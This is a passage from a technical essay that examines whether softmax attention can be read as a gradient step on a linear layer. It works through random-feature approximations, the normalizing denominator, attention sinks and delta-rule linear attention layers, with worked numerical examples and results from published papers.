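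For any φ, however crude, the matrix in the numerator is exactly the weight change from one gradient step. Whether this result applies to softmax attention depends on how closely φ(k)·φ(q) approximates exp(k·q). Ren and Liu's exact match with 1,200 features, for example, was for a random-feature layer, not softmax attention itself.

### Why no fixed map is exact

For n distinct points x_1, …, x_n, the n × n table of exp(x_i·x_j) has rank n, meaning that no row is a linear combination of the others. A map φ with m features produces the table of φ(x_i)·φ(x_j), which is an n × m matrix times its own transpose and so has rank at most m. Any map with fewer than n features therefore gets at least one entry wrong.

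To see why the rank is n, suppose that some combination of the rows, with coefficients c_i, is zero in every column. Multiplying the combination's entry in column j by c_j and summing over j gives Σ_i Σ_j c_i c_j exp(x_i·x_j) = 0. This double sum is the squared length of Σ_i c_i φ(x_i), where φ is the infinite feature map, so that vector is zero. Taking its inner product with φ(y) gives Σ_i c_i exp(x_i·y) = 0 for every vector y, including vectors outside the table. Let y grow in a direction along which all n points have different projections. The exponential with the largest projection outgrows all the others, so its coefficient must be zero. The same argument applies to the remaining terms in turn, so every coefficient is zero.

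For the points −1, 0 and 1, the rows of the table of exp(xy) are (2.72, 1, 0.37), (1, 1, 1) and (0.37, 1, 2.72). Its determinant is 2.55, whereas any map with two features would give 0.

In *Transformers are RNNs* (2020), Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues conclude that an exact linear form of softmax attention is infeasible because its feature map is infinite. Other kernels have exact finite maps. The squared score (k·q)², for instance, needs d² features. Katharopoulos and colleagues calculate that attention with this kernel takes less computation than softmax attention once the text is longer than d² tokens, or 4,096 tokens for d = 64.

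A map built from the demonstrations themselves is a trivial exception to the rank argument. The three-token example has two distinct keys, 1 and −1. Suppose the key 1 has features (1, 0), the key −1 has features (0, 1), and the query has features (exp(q), exp(−q)). These two features reproduce the numerator, 3 exp(q), exactly. But this map needs one feature for every distinct key, and the query's features are its exponential weights on those keys. The map also changes whenever a demonstration adds a new key, whereas a gradient step requires features that are fixed before the training examples arrive.

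The rank argument rules out an exact map, but not a good approximation. A map with far fewer than n features would also give a fast algorithm for approximating attention, so results on how hard attention is to compute are relevant. *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* (Haverbeck, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) summarizes 2023 work by Alman and Song. If the entries of the keys and queries are small enough, Alman and Song's algorithm approximates attention in nearly linear time, with an error that shrinks as a power of n. Above that threshold, they proved that no algorithm substantially faster than n² can guarantee such high accuracy on all inputs. Haverbeck and colleagues extended the proof to crude approximations. When the values are between 0 and 1, always answering 1/2 guarantees an error of at most 1/2, and they proved that no algorithm this fast can guarantee a smaller error.

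Both proofs assume the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), which says roughly that no algorithm for a family of logic problems is much faster than trying every possible answer. SETH was still a standard assumption when Haverbeck and colleagues published their paper in September 2026. The following month, an OpenAI model refuted the weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). SETH implies the weaker hypothesis, so it is also false, and the lower bounds no longer give a reason to think that attention has no fast algorithm. The refutation does not provide such an algorithm. The rank argument does not use SETH and still holds.

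### Positive random features

The best-known finite map comes from the Performer, a transformer that Choromanski and colleagues designed to approximate softmax attention. It relies on a fact about normal distributions. If the components of a random vector w are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of exp(w·z) is exp(‖z‖²/2) for any fixed vector z. Now define a single feature

φ_w(x) = exp(w·x − ‖x‖²/2)

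and multiply the key's feature by the query's. On average, the product is

exp(−‖k‖²/2 − ‖q‖²/2) exp(‖k + q‖²/2) = exp(k·q)

The product is therefore an unbiased estimate of the exponential weight. An estimate from one draw of w is very noisy, so the Performer averages the products over m draws. Every estimated weight is positive because all the features are positive.

The same fact gives the size of the noise. The average of the squared product is exp(2k·q) exp(‖k + q‖²). Subtracting the squared mean, exp(2k·q), and dividing by it gives the variance relative to the true value, which averaging over m draws divides by m:

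relative variance = (exp(‖k + q‖²) − 1) / m

The typical error is the square root of this number:

| ‖k + q‖² | Typical error with 1,200 features | Features needed for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8% | 172 |
| 4 | 21% | 5,360 |
| 9 | 2.6 times the true value | 810,000 |
| 16 | 86 times the true value | 890 million |

In the three-token example, the second row has query 1 and key 1, and the third has query 2 and key 1. If all keys and queries have the same length, ‖k + q‖ is largest when k and q point the same way, so the relative error is greatest for the tokens that should get the most weight. This fits Ren and Liu's finding that some of the larger attention weights were still inaccurate with 1,200 features.

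The last row is not an extreme case. Vaswani and colleagues justified their scaling factor by assuming that the components of keys and queries are independent with variance 1. Under that assumption, a typical key or query with d = 64 has a squared length of 64. Dividing the scores by √64 is equivalent to dividing each squared length by 8, which leaves 8. An orthogonal key and query then have ‖k + q‖² = 16, even though their score is 0. Trained keys and queries may be shorter or longer, but the exponential makes the number of features very sensitive to their length.

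Most estimates are too low, even though the error is 86 times the true value. When ‖k + q‖² is 16, half of the average comes from draws in which w·(k + q) exceeds 16, or four standard deviations. Such a draw occurs about once in 32,000, so 96% of all sets of 1,200 features contain none. Those sets give, on average, half the true value, and rare sets with enormous estimates raise the overall average to the true value.

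Choromanski and colleagues reduce the noise further by making the random vectors orthogonal to one another. They prove that this lowers the relative variance by at least (1 − 1/m) × 2/(d + 2), which is about 0.03 for 64 features in 64 dimensions. That is small compared with the relative variance of 0.84 at ‖k + q‖² = 4, and negligible compared with 139,000 at ‖k + q‖² = 16. This is only the guaranteed minimum, so the improvement may be larger in practice.

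They also prove that the number of features needed for a given accuracy does not depend on the length of the text. This is compatible with the rank argument because the theorem allows a small error in every entry. But the bound, proved for features made from sines and cosines, contains the factor exp(2R²/√d), where R is the largest norm of any key or query before scaling. For R = 8 and d = 64, the factor is exp(16), or about 9 million.

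These formulas describe errors in individual weights. Errors in the attention output can be smaller, because the same random vectors appear in the numerator and the denominator. But when Choromanski and colleagues copied the weights of a pretrained language model into a Performer, its token prediction accuracy started at only 0.07. A little finetuning restored the accuracy. They attribute the initial drop to small errors that grow from layer to layer.

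The Performer also matched an ordinary transformer on protein sequences when both were trained from scratch, but a version with ReLU features, which do not approximate the exponential, did better than both. Good performance alone therefore does not show that a finite feature map reproduces softmax attention accurately.

### Features that can go negative

An older kind of random feature uses sines and cosines. For each random vector w, the map contains sin(w·x) and cos(w·x), both multiplied by exp(‖x‖²/2). Multiplying the features of a key and a query and adding the two products gives

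exp(‖k‖²/2 + ‖q‖²/2) cos(w·(k − q))

This is also right on average, but a cosine can be negative, whereas an exponential weight cannot. The relative variance now depends on the distance between the key and the query:

relative variance = exp(‖k − q‖²) (1 − exp(−‖k − q‖²))² / 2m

So these features are exact when k = q and least accurate when q and k point in opposite directions, which is the reverse of how positive random features behave. For a query of 2 and a key of −2, the true weight is exp(−4), or 0.018. With 1,200 random vectors, the typical error is 1.11, about 61 times the true weight, and the estimate is negative almost half the time.

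Most tokens in a long text have little relevance to a given query, so the denominator can contain many such estimates. They share the same random vectors, so their errors need not cancel. If the estimated denominator is close to zero, the output becomes huge. If it is negative, the output changes sign, which on the step-size view would be a gradient step in the wrong direction. Choromanski and colleagues found that training with these features became unstable or failed entirely. With positive features, the output is always a weighted average of the values, even if the weights are badly wrong.

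*Random Feature Attention* (Peng, Pappas and colleagues, 2021) kept the sines and cosines but rescaled all keys and queries to length 1. The factor exp(‖x‖²/2) is then the same for every token, so it cancels in the division. The kernel becomes exp(k·q/σ²), where σ is a learned scale.

This limits the noise when the softmax gives fairly similar weights to all tokens, but not when it picks out a few. With σ = 1 and 64 random vectors, the typical error for a key and a query in opposite directions is 64% of the true weight. With σ = 1/2, which makes the scores four times as large and the weights less even, the error is 263 times the true weight.

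Peng and colleagues trained language models of two sizes on Wikipedia articles, with 64-dimensional feature maps, and measured perplexity:

| Attention | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 34.5 | 26.2 |
| Random features, exponential kernel | 35.7 | 27.5 |
| Random features, arc-cosine kernel | 37.7 | 28.1 |
| elu + 1 | 40.1 | 30.2 |
| Random features, exponential kernel, with forgetting | 32.7 | 25.0 |

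The arc-cosine kernel uses ReLU in place of sines and cosines, and the elu + 1 map applies a simple function to each component. The layer in the last row also learns to reduce the influence of older tokens. This addition lets it beat softmax attention but makes it less like softmax. As with the Performer on proteins, these models were trained with their feature maps from the start, so their perplexity measures how well they could learn with a finite map, not how well the map would reproduce an existing model's attention.

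### A ratio of unbiased estimates is biased

Random features estimate the numerator and the denominator without bias. The attention output is the ratio of the two, and the average of a ratio is generally not the ratio of the averages. The three-token example with a single positive random feature shows how large the difference can be. The query's feature appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels:

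output = 3 exp(w) / (2 exp(w) + exp(−w))

At q = 1, the numerator averages 8.15 and the denominator 5.80 over all possible w, which exactly match the softmax values. But the output averages 0.906, while softmax attention gives 1.405. A map with only one feature cannot make the output depend on the query, so the average is also 0.906 at q = 2, where softmax attention gives 1.486. With more features, the bias shrinks toward zero.

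Zheng, Wang and Kong (2022), in *Linear Complexity Randomized Self-attention Mechanism*, remove the bias by drawing w from a different distribution while keeping the same output formula. They first pick a token i with probability equal to its softmax weight, then draw w from a normal distribution centered at q + k_i. In the example, at q = 1, this normal distribution is centered at 2 with probability 93.7% and at 0 with probability 6.3%. The average output is then 1.405, exactly the softmax output, even with a single feature.

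However, drawing w requires the softmax weights, so the method is slower than softmax attention itself. It also doesn't help the gradient reading, because each query has its own random vectors. The keys therefore have different features for every query, and a layer trained on those features has to start again for each query. Zheng and colleagues do not prove that every unbiased method must work this way, but theirs loses the shared update that the feature map was supposed to provide.

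They also propose a compromise called LARA, which uses a small number of distributions, each suited to a group of queries. It is biased again, but fast. They compared the methods on image classification and on translation from English to German, where a higher BLEU score means a better translation:

| Attention | Image accuracy | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Performer | 74.29% | 23.7 |
| LARA | 79.48% | 27.0 |
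| Query-specific features | 80.04% | 27.8 |
| Softmax | 79.90% | 27.5 |

The Performer's translation score is the best of those it got with 128, 256 and 512 random samples. It scored slightly worse with 512 than with 128, and training did not converge with 64.

Zheng and colleagues gave each method the same keys, queries and values from a vision transformer and measured the difference from the true softmax output. The Performer's error soon leveled off at a high value as they added samples, while LARA's kept falling. One would expect the Performer's plateau if accuracy depends on rare draws, since going from hundreds of samples to a few thousand seldom adds any. Query-specific features had the lowest error with just one sample. This test is better evidence about approximation than the accuracy of trained models, because the models had no chance to adapt to the approximation.

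### Maps that define a different kernel

Some finite maps do not approximate the exponential even with unlimited features. Katharopoulos and colleagues use elu(x) + 1, which equals x + 1 for positive x and exp(x) otherwise. They apply it to each component separately, so the map has as many features as the key has components. They chose it because it keeps all weights positive and, unlike ReLU, has a nonzero gradient when x is negative.

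In one dimension, the weights are:

| Key and query | exp(kq) | elu + 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2.72 | 4.00 |
| 1 and 2 | 7.39 | 6.00 |
| 1 and −1 | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| −1 and −1 | 2.72 | 0.14 |

The exponential gives the same weight when the query and key are both −1 as when they are both 1. Under elu + 1, the first weight is about 30 times smaller than the second. In the three-token example, elu + 1 attention outputs 1.374 for every query, again because with only one feature, the query's factor cancels when the weights are normalized.

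Ren and Liu name elu + 1 as a possible φ for their dual model. With this map, the gradient step would exactly reproduce elu + 1 attention, not softmax attention. Their theorem about softmax requires φ(k)·φ(q) to equal exp(k·q), which elu + 1 is not designed to approximate. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) notes that the map only meets the requirements of being positive and having a usable gradient.

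The feature map elu + 1 replaces softmax better on some tasks than on others. Katharopoulos and colleagues report results on par with softmax attention, but *A Practical Survey on Faster and Lighter Transformers* (2021) considers it successful only on image generation and describes its speech recognition results as poor. In Peng and colleagues' language models, elu + 1 was clearly the worst option.

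The feature map can also be learned. *Finetuning Pretrained Transformers into RNNs* (2021) replaces the softmax in a pretrained model with a one-layer ReLU network as the feature map, then finetunes the model. In the paper's language modeling task, training diverged with the Performer's features. Hedgehog (2024) also converts pretrained models and uses a small neural network as its feature map. *A Coulomb Particle Model for Learning Kernel Attention in Transformers* (2026) starts from random features and trains the projection vectors to suit the kernel to the task rather than to estimate the exponential.

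After training, a learned map is the same for every prompt and query, so the gradient form of the numerator is exact for the converted model, with a matrix small enough to store. But the converted model, like the retrained RoBERTa, is a new model. To apply the gradient reading to the original model, one would have to show that both models give nearly the same attention outputs on prompts with demonstrations, not just that they score similarly on a benchmark.

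### Fitting the map to a pretrained model

Standard random features treat all directions alike, but the keys and queries of pretrained models vary much more in some directions than in others. In *Data-Aware Random Feature Kernel for Transformers*, Farzam, Mobahi and colleagues (2026) derive the distribution of w that minimizes the average variance when keys and queries are normally distributed. This distribution is more spread out in the directions where the keys and queries vary more.

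In this normal case, the average variance under the standard draw is infinite if the keys and queries have a variance of 1/6 or more in any direction. Under the best draw, the average stays finite for key and query variances up to 1/2. Real keys and queries are bounded, so the average can't be infinite for them, but a few high-variance directions can still make the standard features very inefficient.

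The best distribution for w is usually hard to compute, so Farzam and colleagues' method, DARKFormer, trains a matrix Σ that sets the distribution. This also changes the kernel to exp(qᵀΣk), which equals the softmax kernel only if Σ is the identity matrix. DARKFormer therefore improves the approximation of this new kernel rather than of the softmax kernel.

Farzam and colleagues tested DARKFormer on Gemma, a language model with 2 billion parameters. After finetuning, DARKFormer predicted tokens more accurately than a Performer-type version of the model, but less accurately than softmax attention. The Performer-type version closed much of its gap with DARKFormer over 650,000 steps of finetuning. When only the key, query and value matrices could change (along with Σ in DARKFormer), the gap remained throughout. Farzam and colleagues suggest that, given enough training, the rest of the model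 learns to produce keys and queries that suit the random features. If so, we can learn little from a heavily finetuned Performer about the attention of the model it started from.

Other methods keep the original kernel and reduce the noise. *FAVOR#* (Likhosherstov, Liu and colleagues, 2023) adds adjustable parameters to positive random features, gives a formula for their best values, and reports variance more than e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times smaller. If the variance for a pair with ‖k + q‖² = 16 fell by that factor, reaching a 10% error would take about 40,000 features instead of 890 million, which is still far more than the number of components in a key.

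A more promising approach uses the structure of the trained weights. In *Ghost in the Kernel*, Liu and Zhou (2026) note that the score depends on W_Q and W_K only through their product. The singular values of this product measure how strongly each direction can affect the score, and they fall off almost exponentially in Qwen3-8B, an open language model. If only a few directions matter, a short list of well-chosen features may be enough. Liu and Zhou derive such a list from the singular values and the distribution of the tokens.

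Taylor series terms up to degree 8 reproduce exp(k·q) to within 2.1% for scores between 0 and 4. After merging products that differ only in the order of their factors, this takes about 12 billion features when keys and queries have 64 components, but only 495 when they have 4. A key and a query that both have length 2 and point the same way have a score of 4 and ‖k + q‖² = 16. For such a pair with 4 components, 495 Taylor features would be more accurate than hundreds of millions of random features.

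Features of this kind would also suit the gradient reading, because they depend on the pretrained weights and on typical text but not on the demonstrations or the query. However, Liu and Zhou warn that their expansion may be hard to apply directly, because their theory uses a normal distribution with equal variance in every direction as its reference, while real tokens are very unevenly distributed and hard to model. A direction with a small singular value can still affect the scores if the tokens vary enough along it. The fast decay in Qwen3-8B makes a small and accurate map plausible, but Liu and Zhou leave experiments on pretrained models to future work, and nobody has yet used such a map to reproduce the model's attention outputs.

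## What the denominator changes, and what happens when models drop it

If we allow infinitely many features, the exponential is no longer an obstacle to the gradient reading, and only the denominator separates softmax attention from a trained linear layer. We can then work out exactly how the denominator changes the demonstrations' contribution. Some language models have dropped the denominator for practical reasons, which gives some indication of what it is needed for.

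### Demonstrations displace the zero-shot output

Let Z_demo(q) be the part of the denominator that comes from the demonstrations, and Z_own(q) the part that comes from the query's own prompt. Let A_demo(q) and A_own(q) be the outputs of softmax attention over each part alone, so that A_own(q) is the zero-shot output. The output over the whole prompt is then

softmax attention(q) = λ(q) A_demo(q) + (1 − λ(q)) A_own(q)

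λ(q) = Z_demo(q) / (Z_demo(q) + Z_own(q))

The demonstration share λ(q) is the fraction of the softmax weight that the query places on the demonstrations. In the three-token example:

| | q = 1 | q = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration share λ(q) | 0.532 | 0.505 |
| Average over the demonstrations | 1.762 | 1.964 |
| Zero-shot output | 1 | 1 |
| Softmax attention | 1.405 | 1.486 |

The zero-shot output therefore loses whatever weight the demonstrations gain. The total change is λ(q) (A_demo(q) − A_own(q)), so the demonstrations move the output toward their own average. They have no effect if that average already equals the zero-shot output.

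The difference from linear attention is easy to see if we repeat both demonstrations in the prompt. At q = 1:

| Copies of the demonstrations | Linear attention | Softmax attention |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.405 |
| 2 | 5 | 1.529 |
| 10 | 21 | 1.700 |

Each copy adds 2 to the output of linear attention, as another gradient step of the same size would. With more copies, the softmax output approaches 1.762 but never exceeds it.

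*Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2021) derives this decomposition for prefix tuning, which adapts a frozen model by training a few extra keys and values and placing them before the real ones in every attention layer. The algebra is the same when the extra keys and values come from demonstrations. The paper compares prefix tuning with LoRA, which adds a trained low-rank matrix to a frozen weight matrix. If h is the original output and Δh the modification, LoRA gives h + s Δh with a constant s, while prefix tuning gives (1 − λ) h + λ Δh. LoRA is literally a weight update, and it has the additive form that Dai and colleagues wanted for demonstrations.

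In prefix tuning, Δh does not depend on the original text, but λ does, because the original tokens contribute to the denominator. The same demonstrations therefore have less influence when the query's own prompt contains many tokens with high scores.

The decomposition is exact for any single layer, but A_own(q) exactly equals the zero-shot output only in the first layer. By later layers, the question's tokens have already attended to the demonstrations, which changes their keys and values. This also happens with linear attention.

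### Shifting every key

Adding the same vector c to every key multiplies each exponential weight by exp(c·q). This factor cancels between the numerator and the denominator, so the softmax output stays the same for every query. In linear attention, the same shift adds (c·q) Σ_i v_i to the output, which is equivalent to adding the matrix (Σ_i v_i) ⊗ c to the weights.

In the three-token example, adding 1 to every key moves the demonstration keys from 1 and −1 to 2 and 0, and the own-prompt key from 1 to 2. This raises ΔW_ICL from 2 to 2 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 4 and W_ZSL from 1 to 2. At q = 1, linear attention now outputs 6 instead of 3, while softmax attention still outputs 1.405.

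So the same softmax layer corresponds to many different values of ΔW_ICL, and its outputs give no reason to prefer one. An infinite feature map doesn't solve this problem, because the shift changes the summed weights in feature space from 3φ(1) to 3φ(2), which point in different directions. One can use the keys that the model actually computes, but these may contain a component that doesn't affect its behavior. For example, some transformers add a trained bias vector to every key. Softmax cancels this bias, so it receives no gradient from the training loss, but it would still be part of the supposed weight update. The bias doesn't cancel if position encodings rotate each key by a different angle after the bias is added.

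The invariance requires shifting all the keys together. If we shift only the demonstration keys by 1, the demonstrations' average at q = 1 remains 1.762, but λ rises from 0.532 to 0.755 and the output from 1.405 to 1.575. The average depends only on how the demonstration keys differ from one another, while λ depends on how they compare with the rest of the prompt. When all scores are small, softmax attention is roughly linear attention with the mean key subtracted from every key.

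### An exact gradient step on a larger layer

Softmax attention is one trained linear layer divided by another, and we can combine the two by appending a 1 to every value. Write (v_i, 1) for the longer value. Linear attention over the features then gives

Σ_i (v_i, 1) exp(k_i·q) = (Σ_i (v_i, 1) ⊗ φ(k_i)) φ(q) = (numerator(q), Z(q))

The last component of the output is the denominator, and dividing the other components by it gives softmax attention. Irie and colleagues proved the duality between linear attention and a weight matrix for arbitrary keys and values, so their result also covers these longer values.

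In the example, the larger layer has two outputs. The own-prompt token supplies the starting weights, and the demonstrations supply the update:

| | Numerator weights | Denominator weights |
|---|---|---|
| Own-prompt token | φ(1) | φ(1) |
| Demonstrations | 2φ(1) | φ(1) + φ(−1) |
| Outputs at q = 1 | 8.15 | 5.80 |
| Outputs at q = 2 | 22.17 | 14.91 |

The same weights give both rows of outputs, and the ratios are 1.405 and 1.486. The demonstration with value 0 now has the longer value (0, 1), so it changes the weights and can therefore affect the output.

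Katharopoulos and colleagues store this larger layer as two running sums, which they call the attention memory and the normalizer memory. Both start at zero. Each new token adds the outer product of its value and φ(k) to the attention memory, and adds φ(k) to the normalizer memory. They point out that their formulas could in theory describe a softmax transformer too, since they allow any φ.

For the undivided outputs, the larger layer fully restores the claim behind the gradient reading. The demonstrations produce a single update, the same for every query, which is added to starting weights that do not depend on the demonstrations. The D in Ren and Liu's loss can then be a true constant, such as 1.

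The division still makes the final output depend on the update in an unusual way. Multiplying both the starting weights and the update by 10 leaves every ratio unchanged, so only the size of the update relative to the starting weights matters. Many neural networks trained by gradient descent also apply a fixed nonlinear function to the output of a linear layer, but in those networks the loss measures the error of the final output, and the gradient passes back through the nonlinear function.

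The larger layer takes an exact gradient step on a loss for its undivided outputs, but in general not on a loss for its predictions. Suppose the loss depends on the divided output y for a demonstration's key. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to y, and z the layer's last output before the division. By the chain rule, the error signal is −η g / z for the numerator outputs and η (g·y) / z for the last output. For the update to be a gradient step on this loss, these must equal v and 1, which requires v·y = −1. A demonstration with value 0 cannot satisfy this condition, and there is no reason for other demonstrations to satisfy it.

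### Attention sinks

Trained language models often place much of their attention weight on a token with little relevance to the query, usually the first one in the text. Such a token is called an attention sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) recounts how Xiao and colleagues named the phenomenon. They tried to save memory by keeping only the most recent tokens, but perplexity jumped by orders of magnitude as soon as the first few tokens dropped out. Permanently keeping four initial tokens was enough to bring perplexity back to normal.

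A sink could make the demonstrations' update close to additive. Suppose the sink has value 0 and its exponential weight is a constant S. Its weight then belongs to the denominator both with and without demonstrations:

output(q) = (Σ_own v_j exp(k_j·q) + Σ_demo v_i exp(k_i·q)) / (S + Z_own(q) + Z_demo(q))

If S is much larger than the other two terms in the denominator, the denominator is close to S for every query. What remains is the kernel gradient step with a nearly fixed learning rate of 1/S. Adding a sink with S = 100 to the three-token example gives:

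| | No sink | Sink with S = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| λ at q = 1 and q = 2 | 0.532, 0.505 | 0.029, 0.065 |
| Step size 1/Z(q) at q = 1 and q = 2 | 0.172, 0.067 | 0.0095, 0.0087 |
| Effect of the value-0 demonstration on the output at q = 1 | −6.3% | −0.3% |

At q = 1, the demonstrations shrink the zero-shot output of 0.026 by only 2.9%, but they also add 0.051, about twice the original output. The head therefore still responds strongly to them in relative terms.

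The claim that real sinks have this effect is an inference from the formula. No published work seems to measure λ(q) for demonstrations in a pretrained model, but several findings are relevant to the assumptions.

The evidence that sinks have small values is fairly good. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) draws on earlier analyses to treat the first token's value as approximately zero. The head's output is then a weighted average of the other tokens' values, multiplied by those tokens' total share of the weight. When the sink dominates, this share is approximately the other tokens' part of the denominator divided by S, so multiplying by it cancels the normalization within the average. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) reports that the components of a sink token's value vary much less than those of other tokens' values. This fits a value near zero, although a vector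 with equal nonzero components would also have low variance.

The demonstrations also cannot change the key of a fixed first token because, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains, later tokens never affect the first one. This applies only if the first token is the same with and without demonstrations. Many models put a special start token before every text, and *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) finds that if the start token was always present in training, removing it removes the sink. Models trained without a start token form a slightly weaker sink at whichever token comes first. In such a model, adding demonstrations moves the sink from the first token of the zero-shot prompt to the first token of the first demonstration.

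Sinks do not dominate every head. *Surgery* (2026) reports a strong sink in the first head of layer 32 of Llama3-8B-Instruct and a weak one in the first head of layer 1. The additive approximation may therefore be good in some heads of a model and poor in others. It also requires the sink's score to stay nearly constant across queries, and direct evidence on this is lacking.

OpenAI's gpt-oss models come closer to these assumptions by design. Each head adds a trained constant to its denominator, with no value vector attached. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a test of this design in another model. The constant took over much of the sink's weight in some heads, but in others the first token remained the main sink. MiniMax left the constant out of its final model, partly for this reason.

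Other designers try to remove sinks. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* multiplies the attention output by a gate that depends on the query, and reports that this reduces sinks. The gate lets a head produce almost no output without putting its weight on an irrelevant token. Alibaba Cloud says its Qwen3-Next model uses such a gate for this purpose.

This replacement makes attention harder to read as a gradient step. The gate multiplies the contributions of the demonstrations and the query's own prompt by the same factors, so it cannot undo the displacement. Without a sink, ordinary tokens again make up most of the denominator, and λ(q) can be large.

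### Why some linear models dropped the denominator

The earliest layers of this family had no denominator. Irie and Gershman describe the original fast weight programmer, a design from the early 1990s in which one network writes the weights of another, as an unnormalized linear transformer. Katharopoulos and colleagues included the denominator because they started from softmax attention. In *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber took it out again, along with the plain sum of outer products. They used the delta rule:

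W_new = W + β (v − W φ(k)) ⊗ φ(k)

Like the update in *Longhorn*, this is a gradient step on half the squared error. The layer computes the learning rate β, between 0 and 1, from the current token.

Schlag and colleagues gave two reasons for removing the denominator. When the features are positive, the denominator grows with every token, which can make a long computation unstable. It also fails to balance the delta rule's two operations, writing a new value and erasing the old one. They instead divided the feature vector of each key and query by the sum of its components.

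With this replacement, attention can still be read as a gradient descent step. The new scale of each key or query depends only on that key or query, so no token changes the weight of another. The softmax denominator also rescales tokens, but it is an obstacle because its scale depends on all of them.

In *The Devil in Linear Transformer*, Qin, Han and colleagues (2022) had a different reason, related to training. They calculated how fast an attention weight changes when a score changes. Under softmax, this rate never exceeds 1/4. If the weights are instead plain kernel scores s divided by their sum, the bound is 1/(4|s|), which grows without limit as s approaches zero. For example, if two tokens both have a score of 0.01, each weight is 1/2 and the rate is 25.

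In training, the gradients of linear models with a denominator varied more than those of softmax models. Their relative standard deviation was 0.58 with the elu + 1 feature map and 0.47 for the Performer, compared with 0.25 for softmax. Qin and colleagues removed the denominator and normalized the output with RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its components. The relative standard deviation fell to 0.20.

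The two groups measured what removing the denominator does to perplexity. The numbers are comparable only within a row:

| Layer | With denominator | Without | Without, plus output normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta rule, normalized keys and queries | 29.2 | 28.1 | – |
| Plain sum, context carried over between segments | over 260 | over 1,600 | – |
| Plain sum, elu + 1 | 4.98 | 797.08 | 4.94 |

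The first two rows come from Schlag and colleagues, who trained models with about 90 million parameters on Wikipedia articles. The first row compares models without position encodings. The gap between them almost disappeared on the test set, where perplexity was 31.2 with the denominator and 31.1 without it. All the delta-rule models normalized their keys and queries, because training diverged otherwise.

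The table suggests that these models need some way to limit the size of the output, and that the denominator is only one option. In Qin and colleagues' experiment, replacing the denominator with RMSNorm made almost no difference, but replacing linear attention with softmax in the early layers lowered perplexity from 4.98 to 3.76. They attribute the improvement to correcting linear attention's tendency to spread its weight over distant tokens, which depends on the kernel, not the denominator.

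Algebra explains why the switch to RMSNorm has little effect. Multiplying a vector by a positive number multiplies its root mean square by the same number, so RMSNorm gives the same result for numerator(q) / Z(q) as for numerator(q) alone, apart from the effect of a small constant that prevents division by zero. The denominator therefore has no effect on the output of a layer that ends in RMSNorm, and neither does a demonstration with value 0, because it adds nothing to the numerator. The denominator does not cancel in standard transformers, because they combine the outputs of several heads and add the result to the token's representation before normalizing anything.

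Output normalization brings back some displacement. Suppose the query's own prompt contributes (1, 0) and the demonstrations add (0, 1). RMSNorm turns the zero-shot output into (1.41, 0) and the combined output into (1, 1), so the first component shrinks even though the prompt's contribution has not changed. But the normalization comes after the layer has applied its weights to the query, and those weights are still the exact sum of the two contributions.

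### Delta-rule layers in current models

Some of the largest open-weight models now use layers without a denominator. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, describe a model from Moonshot AI with 48 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for any one token. Three of every four attention layers use Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), and the fourth uses softmax. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) writes the KDA update in a form close to this:

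W_new = W D + β (v − W D k) ⊗ k

Here k is the key after the feature map, and D is a diagonal matrix that makes the memory fade at a different rate for each component of the key. This is the delta rule when D is the identity, and Gated DeltaNet, the layer in Qwen3-Next, when all components share one rate.

*Kimi Linear* uses the gradient reading itself to justify the delta rule. The loss that plain linear attention descends has no minimum, unlike the squared error, so the memory grows without limit and old associations interfere with new ones. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) adds that linear attention lacks softmax's bounded outputs.

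KDA rescales every key and query to length 1 to keep these updates stable. The delta rule multiplies what the memory already returns for a key by 1 − β ‖k‖². With ‖k‖ = 1, this factor lies between 0 and 1. With ‖k‖ = 2 and β = 1, it would be −3, and repeated updates would diverge. *Blending Complementary Memory Systems in Hybrid Quadratic-Linear Transformers* (2025) describes a similar feature map for delta-rule layers, which applies a simple nonlinear function and then rescales the result to length 1, and also stresses that this is important for stability. For keys of length 1, the delta rule is the same as normalized least mean squares.

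In these layers, the denominator's obstacle to the gradient reading is absent by construction. The feature map is also finite and known, so the exponential is not an obstacle either. Even the split into a zero-shot term and an update is exact. Each delta-rule update multiplies the old weights by a matrix that depends only on the new token, then adds a term that also depends only on that token. If the demonstrations leave the memory at W_demo and the question's tokens follow, the final memory is

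W = W_own + W_demo P

W_own is the memory that the question alone would produce starting from zero, and P is the product of the matrices for the question's tokens. The demonstrations do not shrink W_own. The question's tokens may partly erase what the demonstrations stored, but P does not depend on the demonstrations.

We can check this with the three-token example, using the plain keys and β = 1/2. The first demonstration moves the weight from 0 to 1. The second has value 0, but the layer now outputs −1 for its key, so correcting the error lowers the weight to 0.5. The own-prompt token then raises the weight to 0.75. Without demonstrations, that token would have moved it from 0 to 0.5. The demonstrations therefore add 0.25, half of the weight of 0.5 they had produced. The output is 0.75 q for any query.

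As with softmax, the split separates out the zero-shot output only in the first layer, because the demonstrations have already affected the keys and values in later layers. KDA also applies RMSNorm and a gate to each head's output, so the final output is not linear in the weight update, even though that update is exact.

The ablations in Kimi Linear test several components, but none isolates the effect of the missing denominator. Validation perplexity was 5.65 for the full design, 5.67 without the output gate, and 5.70 without a short convolution that mixes neighboring tokens. It rose to 5.77 with only softmax layers and to 5.82 with 15 KDA layers for each softmax layer, so the best perplexity required a fair number of both.

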